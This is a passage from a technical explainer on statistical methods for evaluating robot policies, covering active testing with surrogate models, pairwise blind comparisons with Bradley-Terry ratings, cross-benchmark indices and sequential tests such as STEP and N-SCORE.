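One of their surrogate models is a Gaussian process, a standard tool for estimating an unknown function from scattered measurements. It models the scores at any set of points on the map as jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel, $k(x,x')$, sets how strongly the scores under conditions $x$ and $x'$ vary together. A common choice is $k=e^{-r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between the two conditions divided by a length-scale. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, describes the length-scale as roughly how far one has to move before the function can change significantly.

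Suppose a tester has run $n$ trials and written their scores, relative to the average, in a list $\mathbf y$. For an untested condition $x_*$, the predicted score and its variance are

$$\mu(x_*)=\mathbf k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad \sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k_*.$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between each pair of tested conditions, $\mathbf k_*$ contains the kernel values between $x_*$ and each tested condition, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in a single trial. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and trials close to $x_*$ usually get the most weight.

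Take a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a single trial. At distance $r$ from that trial, the variance is

$$\sigma^2(r)=1-\frac{e^{-2r^2}}{1.1}.$$

The remaining variance is about 0.45 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.99 at a distance of 1.5, so the trial more than halves the variance at the nearer point and barely changes it at the farther one. If the trial scored one point above average, the model would predict a score 0.71 points above average at the nearer point and 0.10 points above average at the farther one.

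A second trial in the same place would lower the variance at the nearer point only from 0.45 to 0.42. A second trial on the opposite side of that point, also 0.5 away, would lower it to 0.17. Spreading trials out therefore reduces this model's uncertainty much more than repeating them.

The formula for the variance does not include the scores $\mathbf y$, so, as *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out, the uncertainty left after a trial does not depend on its result. With the kernel and noise level fixed, a tester can calculate before running a trial how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

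### Four networks that can disagree

This kernel assumes that scores change smoothly, which suits a policy that gradually gets worse towards the edge of the table. It would blur a sudden boundary between positions where the policy always succeeds and those where it always fails. A neural network can fit a sharper boundary, but a single network doesn't directly show where it lacks data.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, dealt with this by training several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $M$ networks, the combined prediction has

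$$\bar\mu=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\left(\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m^2-\bar\mu^2\right).$$

The average of the $\sigma_m^2$ is the predicted scatter between trials under the same conditions. The part in brackets measures how much the networks' means differ. Networks fitted to the same trials tend to give similar predictions near those trials and different ones elsewhere, so large differences suggest where more testing would help. This pattern isn't guaranteed, however, and the predictions can all be wrong in the same way in a region without data.

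Liao and colleagues used four networks, each with four hidden layers of 32 units.

### Reducing uncertainty over the whole map

The simplest selection rule is to run the next trial where the surrogate's standard deviation is largest. With a Gaussian process, this tends to push trials towards the edges of the map, where a trial has neighbours on only one side. *Model-based Design for GPs*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook, describes the same tendency in designs that maximise entropy, and contrasts them with designs that minimise average variance, which mostly avoid the boundary.

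Liao and colleagues also tried a rule based on that average, called negative integrated posterior variance in BoTorch, a software library for this kind of selection. For each candidate $x$, it computes the variance that would remain at each of the $N$ points on the map, and picks

$$x_{\text{next}}=\arg\min_x\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma^2(x_j\mid x).$$

With five positions in a row, 0.5 apart, and the kernel and noise from the example above, every position has a variance of 1 before any trials, so the standard-deviation rule ranks them equally. A trial in the middle would leave an average variance of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for a trial at one end, so the integrated rule selects the middle.

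They compared these rules with BALD, the information-gain score that Anwar and colleagues used. BALD measures information about the surrogate's parameters, but Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that this information may not improve the predictions of interest. When most of the candidates were irrelevant to the task, BALD could do worse than choosing at random. Their alternative, expected predictive information gain, measures how much a trial's result would reveal about the result under a condition drawn at random from those of interest. A tester who expects most kitchens to have high counters could give those heights more weight in that draw.

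This weakness matters less on Liao and colleagues' maps, because every candidate trial is itself a condition whose score the tester wants to know.

### How many trials active testing saved

Liao and colleagues began each active run with 30 random trials to ease the cold start. If the model is a Gaussian process, these trials also give a first estimate of its length-scale.

Like Anwar and colleagues, they measured the error in the mean (here the root mean squared error) and the log-likelihood. Active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the lowest error that random testing reached within 100 trials, and 50 to 65 fewer to match random testing's best log-likelihood.

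Anwar and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with little improvement in log-likelihood. The results may differ because the surrogate can use measurable distances between positions and heights, whereas the wording of an instruction only roughly indicates which tasks are alike.

A deep ensemble with BALD performed best on the two measures together. Liao and colleagues compared selection rules using a Gaussian process as the surrogate, and BALD had the best log-likelihood and about the same mean error as the variance-based rules. When they compared surrogates using BALD, the ensemble reduced mean error fastest.

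That makes the savings harder to interpret, because the random-testing results all came from a Gaussian process. Some of the ensemble's advantage over random testing may come from the ensemble itself. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that random testing would work with any regression model, so a tester could fit an ensemble to random trials too. Fitting the same ensemble to both sets of trials would show how much the choice of trials contributes.

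Random testing was also a strong baseline, and most of the active methods matched or beat it. With 100 random trials and only three factors, few parts of the map are far from a tested point. Gramacy notes that designs based on a Gaussian process often look much like evenly spread points, and warns that they are "not better by default". Evenly spaced trials would probably be harder to beat than random ones, and choosing them requires no surrogate. Active testing's results also varied less from run to run, which matters because a laboratory usually evaluates a policy once and can't average out an unlucky sample.

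For every method, the mean error levelled off above zero. Liao and colleagues suggest that this could come from an imperfect surrogate, too little data, inconsistent scoring or randomness in the policy. They ran each combination only once because the policy behaved consistently in the conditions they repeated. Repeating a sample of conditions across the map would show how much of the remaining error is due to chance, which single runs can't show.

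The savings are measured in trials and don't include the time it takes to move the table or camera. A tester with 100 random trials can sort them in advance by height and camera, and needs only eight changes to cover all nine combinations. An active tester can't sort trials in advance if they depend on earlier results. Suppose each trial takes one minute, each change adds another, and the active choices fall evenly across the nine combinations. Random testing would take 108 minutes. Active testing with 60 to 80 trials, including 30 random ones sorted in advance, would take between 95 and 132 minutes, so the saving could disappear. The switching penalty that Anwar and colleagues used would help reduce the number of changes.

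### Which conditions changed the score most

The policy's score was most sensitive to the object's position, slightly less to the camera position and least to the table height. Liao and colleagues caution that this order depends on how far they moved each. The new object positions were about 6 inches from those in the demonstrations, the new camera position was about 2.5 feet from the old ones, and the new table height differed by an inch.

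*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a study of simulated household tasks, shows that which kind of change lowers success most can depend on how large each change is. The mildest blurring of the camera image lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, while the largest change in the robot's starting position lowered it by 26. The strongest blurring lowered it by 74 points, to zero.

How much a change in the scene affects performance also depends on the policy. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered scenes from the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Moving the camera reduced π0's success rate from 94% to 16%, while adding or moving objects reduced it only to 70%. On the same altered scenes, a newer policy in *EffectWAM* (2026) still succeeded more than 91% of the time when the camera view changed.

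Liao and colleagues also report that the effects of several changes roughly add up. If a new camera position costs one point and a new height costs half a point, both together cost about one and a half. This would make testing much easier, since a tester could measure each change separately and skip most of the combinations. But some of their own results don't fit. Before a later experiment with the pot task, the average scores out of 6 in part of the map were:

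| Table height | Camera at the back | Camera at the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |

Lowering the table reduced the score by 0.63 points with the camera at the back and by 2.83 with it at the right. If the effects were additive, the score for the low table and right-hand camera would have been about 3.2 instead of 1.0. Table height and camera position can therefore interact strongly, although all four combinations use heights and camera positions from the demonstrations, and the claim of additivity concerns changes to new ones.

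*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that two changes together were usually about as harmful as the worse one alone. This held for 16 of 21 pairs in simulation. On a real robot, the success rate was 92% normally, 81% with new distractor objects, 53% with a new table texture and 50% with both. If the two losses added up, the success rate with both changes would be 42%. Over 36 trials, 42% and 50% differ by only three successes, so the real-robot result is compatible with either pattern.

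Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes reduced success more than they would if their effects were independent, which they define as multiplying. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% after either change alone. After both changes, independent effects would leave 40% success ($0.6\times0.6/0.9$), while additive losses would leave 30%. The finding is therefore consistent with additive effects, but it conflicts with Xie and colleagues' pattern, which would leave 60%.

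Liao and colleagues also used the maps to decide where to record more demonstrations. They compared recording in conditions where the policy had failed during testing with recording anywhere on the map where the surrogate confidently predicted a low score. In the cup task, retraining on demonstrations from the observed failures raised the average score by 0.61 out of 3. Using the predicted failures raised it by only 0.45, even though the policy had started with a lower average score in those conditions (0.23, against 0.50 for the observed failures).

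### Conditions new to the policy but not to the surrogate

Liao and colleagues conclude that the surrogate can accurately predict how the policy performs outside its training conditions. The demonstrations used table heights of 1 and 3 inches and cameras at the back and at the right. The new conditions were a height of 2 inches, a camera between those two, and objects in the two diagonally opposite quarters of the table without demonstrations. The policy had therefore practised on the left, right, near and far halves of the table, but not in those combinations.

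These conditions were not part of the policy's training, but the surrogate could learn about them directly because the testing procedure could include them. About a third of the map uses the new camera position, so 100 random trials would include about 33 from it. The experiment therefore shows that a surrogate can predict scores between tested conditions, including conditions new to the policy. It doesn't show that the surrogate could predict the score for an untested camera position or for a table higher than any on the map.

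A harder test would be to withhold every trial with the new camera position, fit the surrogate to the rest and predict the withheld scores. Even that camera lies between two familiar ones, though the policy may still fail there. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real-robot policies from three camera positions used in training and three new ones. With the familiar cameras, a conventionally trained policy succeeded in 80 of 90 trials. From a new camera that was between two of them but higher and angled more steeply down, it failed all ten attempts at a task with a headphone stand.

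## Pooling comparisons from many laboratories and benchmarks

Liao and colleagues' maps describe one policy on one table. Another laboratory has different lighting, cups and camera mounts, so matching the first laboratory's scenes is hard even with the same robot. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead lets testers choose their own scenes and tasks, and requires only that they run two policies back to back from nearly the same starting arrangement.

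### Blind comparisons at seven universities

Every site had a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper on a mobile table, in a configuration called DROID. The seven policies were all the public ones that Atreya and colleagues knew to work on DROID in unfamiliar rooms without further training. A comparison went as follows:

1. The tester asked a central server for two policies. The server drew them at random and returned only their network addresses, so the tester didn't know which they were.
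2. The tester arranged a scene and wrote an instruction.
3. The tester ran policy A until it finished or ran out of time, restored the scene and ran policy B.
4. The tester gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and wrote down why.

The sites ran 612 comparisons, or about 29 for each of the 21 possible pairs of policies.

In 11% of the comparisons, the tester's preference didn't match the progress scores, usually because of how the policies moved. In one case both policies completed the task, but the tester preferred the one that did it on the first try. A ranking based on preferences therefore rewards speed and decisiveness as well as success, so the higher-ranked of two policies may not have the higher success rate.

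### Turning wins into ratings

The usual way to turn such results into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each policy has one number, its ability $\theta$, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

The odds of A winning are then $e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$ to 1. Fitting the model means finding the abilities that make the recorded wins and losses most probable, which is a form of logistic regression. Leaderboards usually rescale the abilities to match chess ratings, which Arena, a chatbot leaderboard, calls "purely cosmetic". On that scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1, or 76%.

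The model can rank policies that have not been compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C at 12 to 1. In rating points, the leads of 191 and 241 add up to 432. This only works if ability is roughly one-dimensional. If A is good with cloth, B with drawers and C at stacking, A could usually beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A, a cycle that the model cannot reproduce with one score per policy.

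### Hidden groups of tasks

When testers choose their own tasks, some will be so easy or so hard that both policies get the same result, and some will suit one policy much better than the other. The standard model treats all of this as noise. Atreya and colleagues instead assume that every comparison belongs to one of $T$ hidden groups of tasks. Group $t$ contains a share $\nu_t$ of the comparisons and has a difficulty $\tau_t$, and each policy has an adjustment $\psi_t$ for how well that group suits it. A wins if it solves the task and B does not:

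$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nu_t\;\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\big[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\big].$$

Within a group, dividing the probability that A wins by the probability that B wins gives

$$\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B\mid t)}{P(B\text{ beats }A\mid t)}=e^{(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t})-(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t})}.$$

The difficulty cancels out. It affects how often either policy wins, and the adjustments affect which one does. If two policies have equal ability but adjustments of +1 and −1 for some group, the first is about 7.4 times as likely to win there as the second.

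The comparisons come without group labels, so the fitting procedure, called expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the groups and updating everything else. It first computes the probability that each comparison came from each group. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and the current estimates are that A beats B 60% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. If A won, the comparison counts as 0.75 of a result in the first group and 0.25 of one in the second. The procedure then changes the abilities, difficulties and policy-specific adjustments to fit these weighted results better, sets each $\nu_t$ to the average weight of its group, and repeats, for up to 60 rounds by default.

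The model estimates each group's difficulty from all the comparisons assigned to that group, whichever policies took part, so no policy has to attempt every task. But this makes the model very flexible. With seven policies and the default of 60 groups, it has nearly 550 free parameters for 612 comparisons, including 420 adjustments, one for each policy in each group. A penalty keeps the abilities and adjustments small, but the adjustment for a single group is probably not a reliable guide to how a policy does on any particular kind of task.

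The version that allows ties is also flawed, because its probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie do not always sum to 1. With the tie parameter at its starting value of 0.5, they sum to 0.75 for two policies that each succeed half the time, and to 0.27 for two that each succeed 90% of the time. This may push the fit towards groups of middling difficulty.

### How well the ranking matched full testing

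To check the rankings, Atreya and colleagues had the testers run the other five policies on the same task after every comparison. This brought the total to 4,284 trials, and each policy's average progress score gave a reference ranking. The researchers also had results from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy.

The pairwise comparisons reproduced the reference ranking much better than the conventional evaluation did, and the model with hidden groups did better than plain Bradley-Terry. About 100 comparisons, or 200 trials, were enough for a good ranking.

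Part of this advantage comes from the design of the check. The reference ranking averages over the same tasks and scenes as the comparisons, and two of the seven scores on each task come from the compared trials, whereas the conventional evaluation used other tasks. The experiment shows that running two policies per task can largely recover the ranking obtained by running all seven. It does not show whether the ranking would hold at an eighth laboratory, but a reference ranking from sites left out of the comparisons could.

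### Unfinished assignments and small samples

Atreya and colleagues opened the system to other teams. A team earns a credit for each comparison it runs and can use the credit to have its own policy compared. This gives teams a reason to run comparisons, but it also means that many testers have their own policies in the ranking.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning* reports that by June 2026 some teams were often not completing the evaluations they had been assigned, and discusses this as a case of benchmark hacking. Blind assignment protects a ranking only if testers report every result, because a team may recognise its own policy from the way it moves. If a policy wins half its comparisons, but its team reports every win and abandons half the losses, the record will show two wins for every loss, which corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points.

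The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons as low-sample. One of them, from the Chinese start-up Spirit, was competing for first place. A policy with few comparisons can easily rank that high by luck. By the 95% Wilson interval, a policy that wins seven of ten comparisons against average opponents could have a rating from about 70 points below theirs to 370 above. Uneven samples can also make the whole ranking less accurate. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that, in tests on language-model data, Bradley-Terry could be accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons.

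### Robots that reset and score their own trials

There would be more comparisons if each one took less of a person's time. The evaluation of OpenVLA, for example, took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of labour. In response to evaluations like this, *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) ran nearly all of its trials without a human tester.

To set up a task, someone records about 1,000 images of successes and failures, which takes under ten minutes, and fine-tunes a vision-language model to answer a question such as whether the drawer is open. The person then records about 100 demonstrations of resetting the scene after both successful and failed trials, and fine-tunes a second policy on them. Another classifier checks each reset, and the system repeats it if necessary. Software keeps the arm inside a safe area and restarts failed motors. If an object falls off the table,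 the system calls a person.

One robot ran about 500 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that the system reduced supervision time by more than 99%. At about 500 trials a day, one robot would take a month to run the 15,000 trials for ten policies and 50 tasks. But someone must first spend one to three hours preparing each new task, or 50 to 150 hours for all 50. The system is much better suited to testing many checkpoints on a few tasks, and Zhou and colleagues built it for five tasks in three scenes.

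Automatic scoring also introduces an error that more trials won't remove. If the classifier mislabeled 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 14% of the time, and more trials would only make that wrong figure look more certain. Zhou and colleagues found that their automatic results closely matched human evaluations.

Some tasks need no learned reset. armnet runs a public robot cell where policies press buttons on a box. The buttons spring back up and the box registers each press, so anyone can submit a policy and get 20 scored trials.

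### Paid operators and more than 100 robots

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used paid human operators. The project, whose founders include Hugging Face and a laboratory at the National University of Singapore, has up to 30 full-time operators and over 100 robots in five countries. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, its operators ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7), with no training for the specific tasks. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that the partners also plan to publish recordings of every trial, including failures.

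Each comparison used a different task. Nguyen and colleagues rate the policies from their successes and failures rather than from preferences. The probability that policy $p$ succeeds at task $t$ is

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta_p-\beta_t),$$

where $\beta_t$ is the task's difficulty. Two results say little about one task, so the operator also rates its difficulty from 1 to 10, and the model uses this as a first guess at $\beta_t$. If both policies then succeed at a task rated 8, the model lowers its estimate of the difficulty. The operator records the rating along with the results, however, so watching both policies fail may make a task seem harder.

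On this leaderboard, a rating 400 points higher means ten times the odds of success on the same task. That would raise a policy's chance of success from 50% to 91%, but only from 1% to about 9%. The model has no equivalent of RoboArena's adjustments, so a policy with a higher rating must have a higher predicted success rate on every task.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the ranking by splitting the sites at random into two halves and ranking the systems separately in each. For the Franka arm and a two-armed robot, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For the low-cost SO-101 arm, the figure was 59%, compared with 50% expected from random orderings.

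They also tested a rule for choosing which pair to compare next. After a first round, the server picks pair $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of the pair's result and $n_a$ is the number of comparisons so far. This is roughly how much one more comparison would shrink the standard error. With equal variances, a pair with 5 comparisons is 28 times as likely to come up as a pair with 50. The rule reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while uniform sampling needed roughly 1,000. With eight systems there are 28 pairs, so 90% agreement still leaves about three in the wrong order. The final ranking is also an estimate, and for the SO-101 evidently a shaky one.

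### Joining benchmarks that share only some policies

Most policies have never run on a shared network, but many have scores on public benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines these scores into one rating per policy. Playground sells evaluations of robot policies, so it has a commercial interest in people using the index.

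Results from different benchmarks can be combined when some policies appear on more than one. If A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C on another, then A and C can be compared through B, even though they have never attempted the same task. But if B happens to be unusually bad at the tasks on the first benchmark, A will look too strong compared with C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar method for AI models generally, an index that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

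In Playground's index, each 400 points of lead over a rival multiplies a policy's odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark by ten. The odds are about 100 to 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, would outscore π0, the best policy in the index two years earlier.

The 100 to 1 odds are not odds of completing a task. If two policies succeed in 12% and 8% of trials, and each runs 1,000 trials, the stronger one will almost always finish ahead, even though its odds of success are only about 1.6 times as high. In the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, which uses real robots, the top language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Someone considering the model for a kitchen would need those figures more than the 100 to 1 odds.

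### Predicting robot skill from coding scores

Language models control robots by writing code, so their coding scores might predict their robot ratings without any robot trials. Playground compared coding scores with robot ratings for 21 language models, using each model's average percentile across 13 coding benchmarks as its coding score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order.

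It then fitted a trend line to the 13 models released before October 2026 and compared newer models with it. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points above the line. Since $10^{382/400}\approx 9$, its odds of outscoring any given rival were about nine times what the line predicted from its coding scores. Where the line predicted an even match, the rating gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 90% chance of outscoring its rival. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above the line, so its odds were about three times the prediction. Earlier models typically fell within 90 to 160 points of the line.

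Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, the percentile rose much more, from 64 to 84, but the rating rose by only 70 points. Carbon stayed close to the trend line, so the line probably does not fail for all strong coders. Adding a measure of general ability to the prediction reduced the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's predicted and actual ratings only to 362 points.

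Playground believes that the laboratories have started fine-tuning their models for robots, but says its public results can't establish the cause. If that is right, coding skill predicted robot skill among older models because they had learned both from similar general training, and the prediction failed once a developer trained a model directly for one of the two. The rank correlation can stay high despite this failure because it depends only on the order of the models, so a model near the top of both lists can be far above the trend and hardly change the correlation. The surrogates that predict untested cells in a table have the same weakness, as GPT-6 Astra's unexpected success at push_T showed. A few robot trials of the new model would have revealed the error.

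### What one rating hides

Besides the blind comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, and ran 25 trials per model and task. These are the success rates on the Franka arm, in per cent:

| Policy | Close laptop | Mug on coaster | Open drawer | Marker in holder | Towel in basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
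| π0.5 | 68 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 96 | 84 |
| MolmoAct2 | 28 | 56 | 0 | 88 | 100 | 54 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 76 | 56 | 42 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 20 | 48 | 100 | 0 | 36 | 41 |
| G0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 16 |

GR00T and LingBot have nearly the same average, but LingBot opened the drawer every time and never got the marker into its holder. MolmoAct2 has a higher average than LingBot but never opened the drawer. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, since the 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in 25 trials has an upper limit of 13%.

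General-purpose models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that results varied substantially across the test categories of *RoboColiseum*, a simulated benchmark unrelated to the similarly named RoboColosseum. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Claude was better at spatial understanding and general manipulation, and GPT-6 Astra at following instructions and coping with disturbances. A dedicated robot policy beat both at general manipulation. A top rank on Playground's index also doesn't guarantee success on new tasks. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which rank first and second on that index, both scored zero for manipulation on a new test set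 in workplaces such as a milk-tea counter.

A rating also applies only to the way the testers used the policy. In the blind comparisons on the Franka arm, where nobody had fine-tuned the policies for the tasks, G0.5 ranked second among the five vision-language-action models and π0.5 ranked last. After fine-tuning for the five tasks in the table, π0.5 succeeded 84% of the time and G0.5 succeeded 16% of the time. The two experiments used different tasks and different starting checkpoints, so the reversal has several possible causes. But a buyer who relied on the first ranking to choose a policy to fine-tune for those five tasks would have picked the much less successful one.

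## Ranking policies with a limited chance of error

Confirming that a policy's success rate has risen from 50% to 70% takes about 93 trials of each version. Confirming a rise from 95% to 97% takes about 1,500 trials of each, even though both improvements remove two fifths of the failures.

These figures assume a tester who accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power). If the two success rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, with average $\bar p$, each policy needs approximately

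$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

trials. Results vary less when a policy nearly always succeeds, which makes the top of the fraction about six times smaller in the second case. But the gap is ten times smaller, so its square is a hundred times smaller. At 90 seconds per trial, testing both versions would take about 75 hours. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a good signal takes so long to get once models do fairly well.

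The problem arises even with policies that often fail. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compared two public vision-language-action models, Octo and OpenVLA, at putting a carrot on a plate. After 100 trials each, Octo had succeeded 68% of the time and OpenVLA 76%, and each had led at some point. If those were the true rates, even an ideal test would have only about a 50% chance of confirming the difference with 200 trials of each policy, and would need about 500 of each for an 80% chance.

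### Stopping when the result looks significant

To use the formula, a tester has to guess the gap before measuring it. If the tester instead runs a few trials, tests for a difference, and continues only if the result is unclear, each extra test raises the chance of a false result. If a tester applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, two equally good policies will appear different about 19% of the time. With 50 tests, the figure is about 32%.

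Snyder and colleagues simulated this mistake with Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, and the false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit. Adding trials to an inconclusive experiment and testing again causes the same problem.

Their alternative, called STEP, spreads the permitted chance of error over the experiment. The tester sets a total limit $\alpha$ on that chance and a maximum number of trials $N_{\max}$. The null hypothesis, the claim to disprove, is that the new policy is no better than the old one. By trial $n$, the chance of having wrongly rejected it can be at most $\alpha n/N_{\max}$. With a limit of 5% and a maximum of 50 trials, this allowance grows by 0.1 percentage points per trial.

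Suppose the new policy succeeds in its first three trials and the old one fails all three. If the policies were equally good, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which is above the allowance of 0.3%. If the fourth pair of trials went the same way, the chance would be at most 1 in 256, or 0.39%, which is within the allowance of 0.4%, and the tester could stop. STEP calculates in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial, and makes the set of such combinations as large as the allowance permits.

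In a towel-folding task, two checkpoints succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each. In the carrot task, neither STEP nor two other sequential tests had reached a decision after 100 trials.

### Betting against "no better"

STEP accepts only yes-or-no results and needs a maximum number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* introduced a successor, N-SCORE, that accepts any score between 0 and 1 and needs no maximum. N-SCORE treats the comparison as a series of bets against the claim that the new policy is no better.

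The tester starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each pair of trials, the tester chooses a stake $\xi_n$ between 0 and 1. If the new policy then scores $r_{1,n}$ and the old one $r_{0,n}$, the money changes from $X_{n-1}$ to

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\,\big[1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big].$$

If the new policy is no better, the average value of $r_{1,n}-r_{0,n}$ is zero or negative. Each bet is then fair or unfavourable, whatever the stake, and the expected amount of money never rises above one dollar. Suppose the tester will stop on reaching 20 dollars, and let $q$ be the chance that this ever happens. The expected amount is at least $20q$ and at most 1, so $q$ is at most 5%. In general,

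$$P\!\left(X_n\ge \tfrac1\alpha \text{ at any time}\right)\le\alpha,$$

a result known as Ville's inequality. Because the limit covers all times together, the tester can look after every trial, stop early, or add more trials to an unclear result. None of this raises the chance of a false positive above $\alpha$.

With a stake of 0.5 and yes-or-no results, the tester's money grows by half when only the new policy succeeds and halves when only the old one does. Eight wins in a row would turn one dollar into $25.63. One win and one loss would leave only 75 cents, so a tester who stakes too much can lose money even when the new policy is better.

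If $a$ is the chance that only the new policy succeeds and $b$ the chance that only the old one does, the money grows fastest with a stake of $(a-b)/(a+b)$. For success rates of 70% and 50%, this stake is 0.4, and the money reaches 20 dollars after roughly 73 pairs of trials. For 97% and 95%, it takes roughly 1,140 pairs, so good policies remain hard to compare. Testers don't know $a$ and $b$, so N-SCORE estimates the best stake from earlier results. A bad estimate wastes trials but doesn't affect the error limit.

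Progress scores can speed up the comparison. When both policies fail, a yes-or-no score leaves the money unchanged. But if one policy completed 80% of the task and the other 40%, progress scores would increase the money by a fifth at a stake of 0.5.

### How Toyota gathered its trials

Much of the evidence for N-SCORE comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at Toyota Research Institute. A large behavior model is a policy trained on many tasks, in this case on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team wanted to know whether fine-tuning such a model for one task works better than training a policy on that task alone.

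The team reports 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and over 47,000 in simulation. In one of the eight real-world tasks, the robot cores an apple, unsheathes a knife, slices the apple, wipes the knife and puts it away. Under each set of conditions, each policy attempted each task 50 times on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation.

The real trials were grouped into bundles. In each bundle, the tester ran every policy from the same starting arrangement, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. Between runs, the tester restored the scene by matching the live camera image to a reference picture. Any change in light during the day would affect all the policies about equally.

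Testers also answered yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task, which gave a progress score. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds of testing, and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them. The team aimed for success rates near 50%, because differences between policies are hard to see when nearly all trials succeed or nearly all fail.

*Beyond Binary Success* replayed the records for ten comparisons between the fine-tuned model and the single-task policy, five in simulation and five on real robots. The total numbers of trials were:

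| Trials | Fixed-size test | STEP, yes-or-no results | N-SCORE, yes-or-no results | N-SCORE, progress scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Real | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 |

An undecided comparison counts as using all its trials. The headline savings, 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and more than 50% fewer than STEP, come from the simulated tasks. On real robots, N-SCORE saved 43% and 24%, respectively. The savings over fixed-size tests also depend on the size of those tests. The choice of 50 trials per policy was arbitrary, and the savings would have been smaller with 20.

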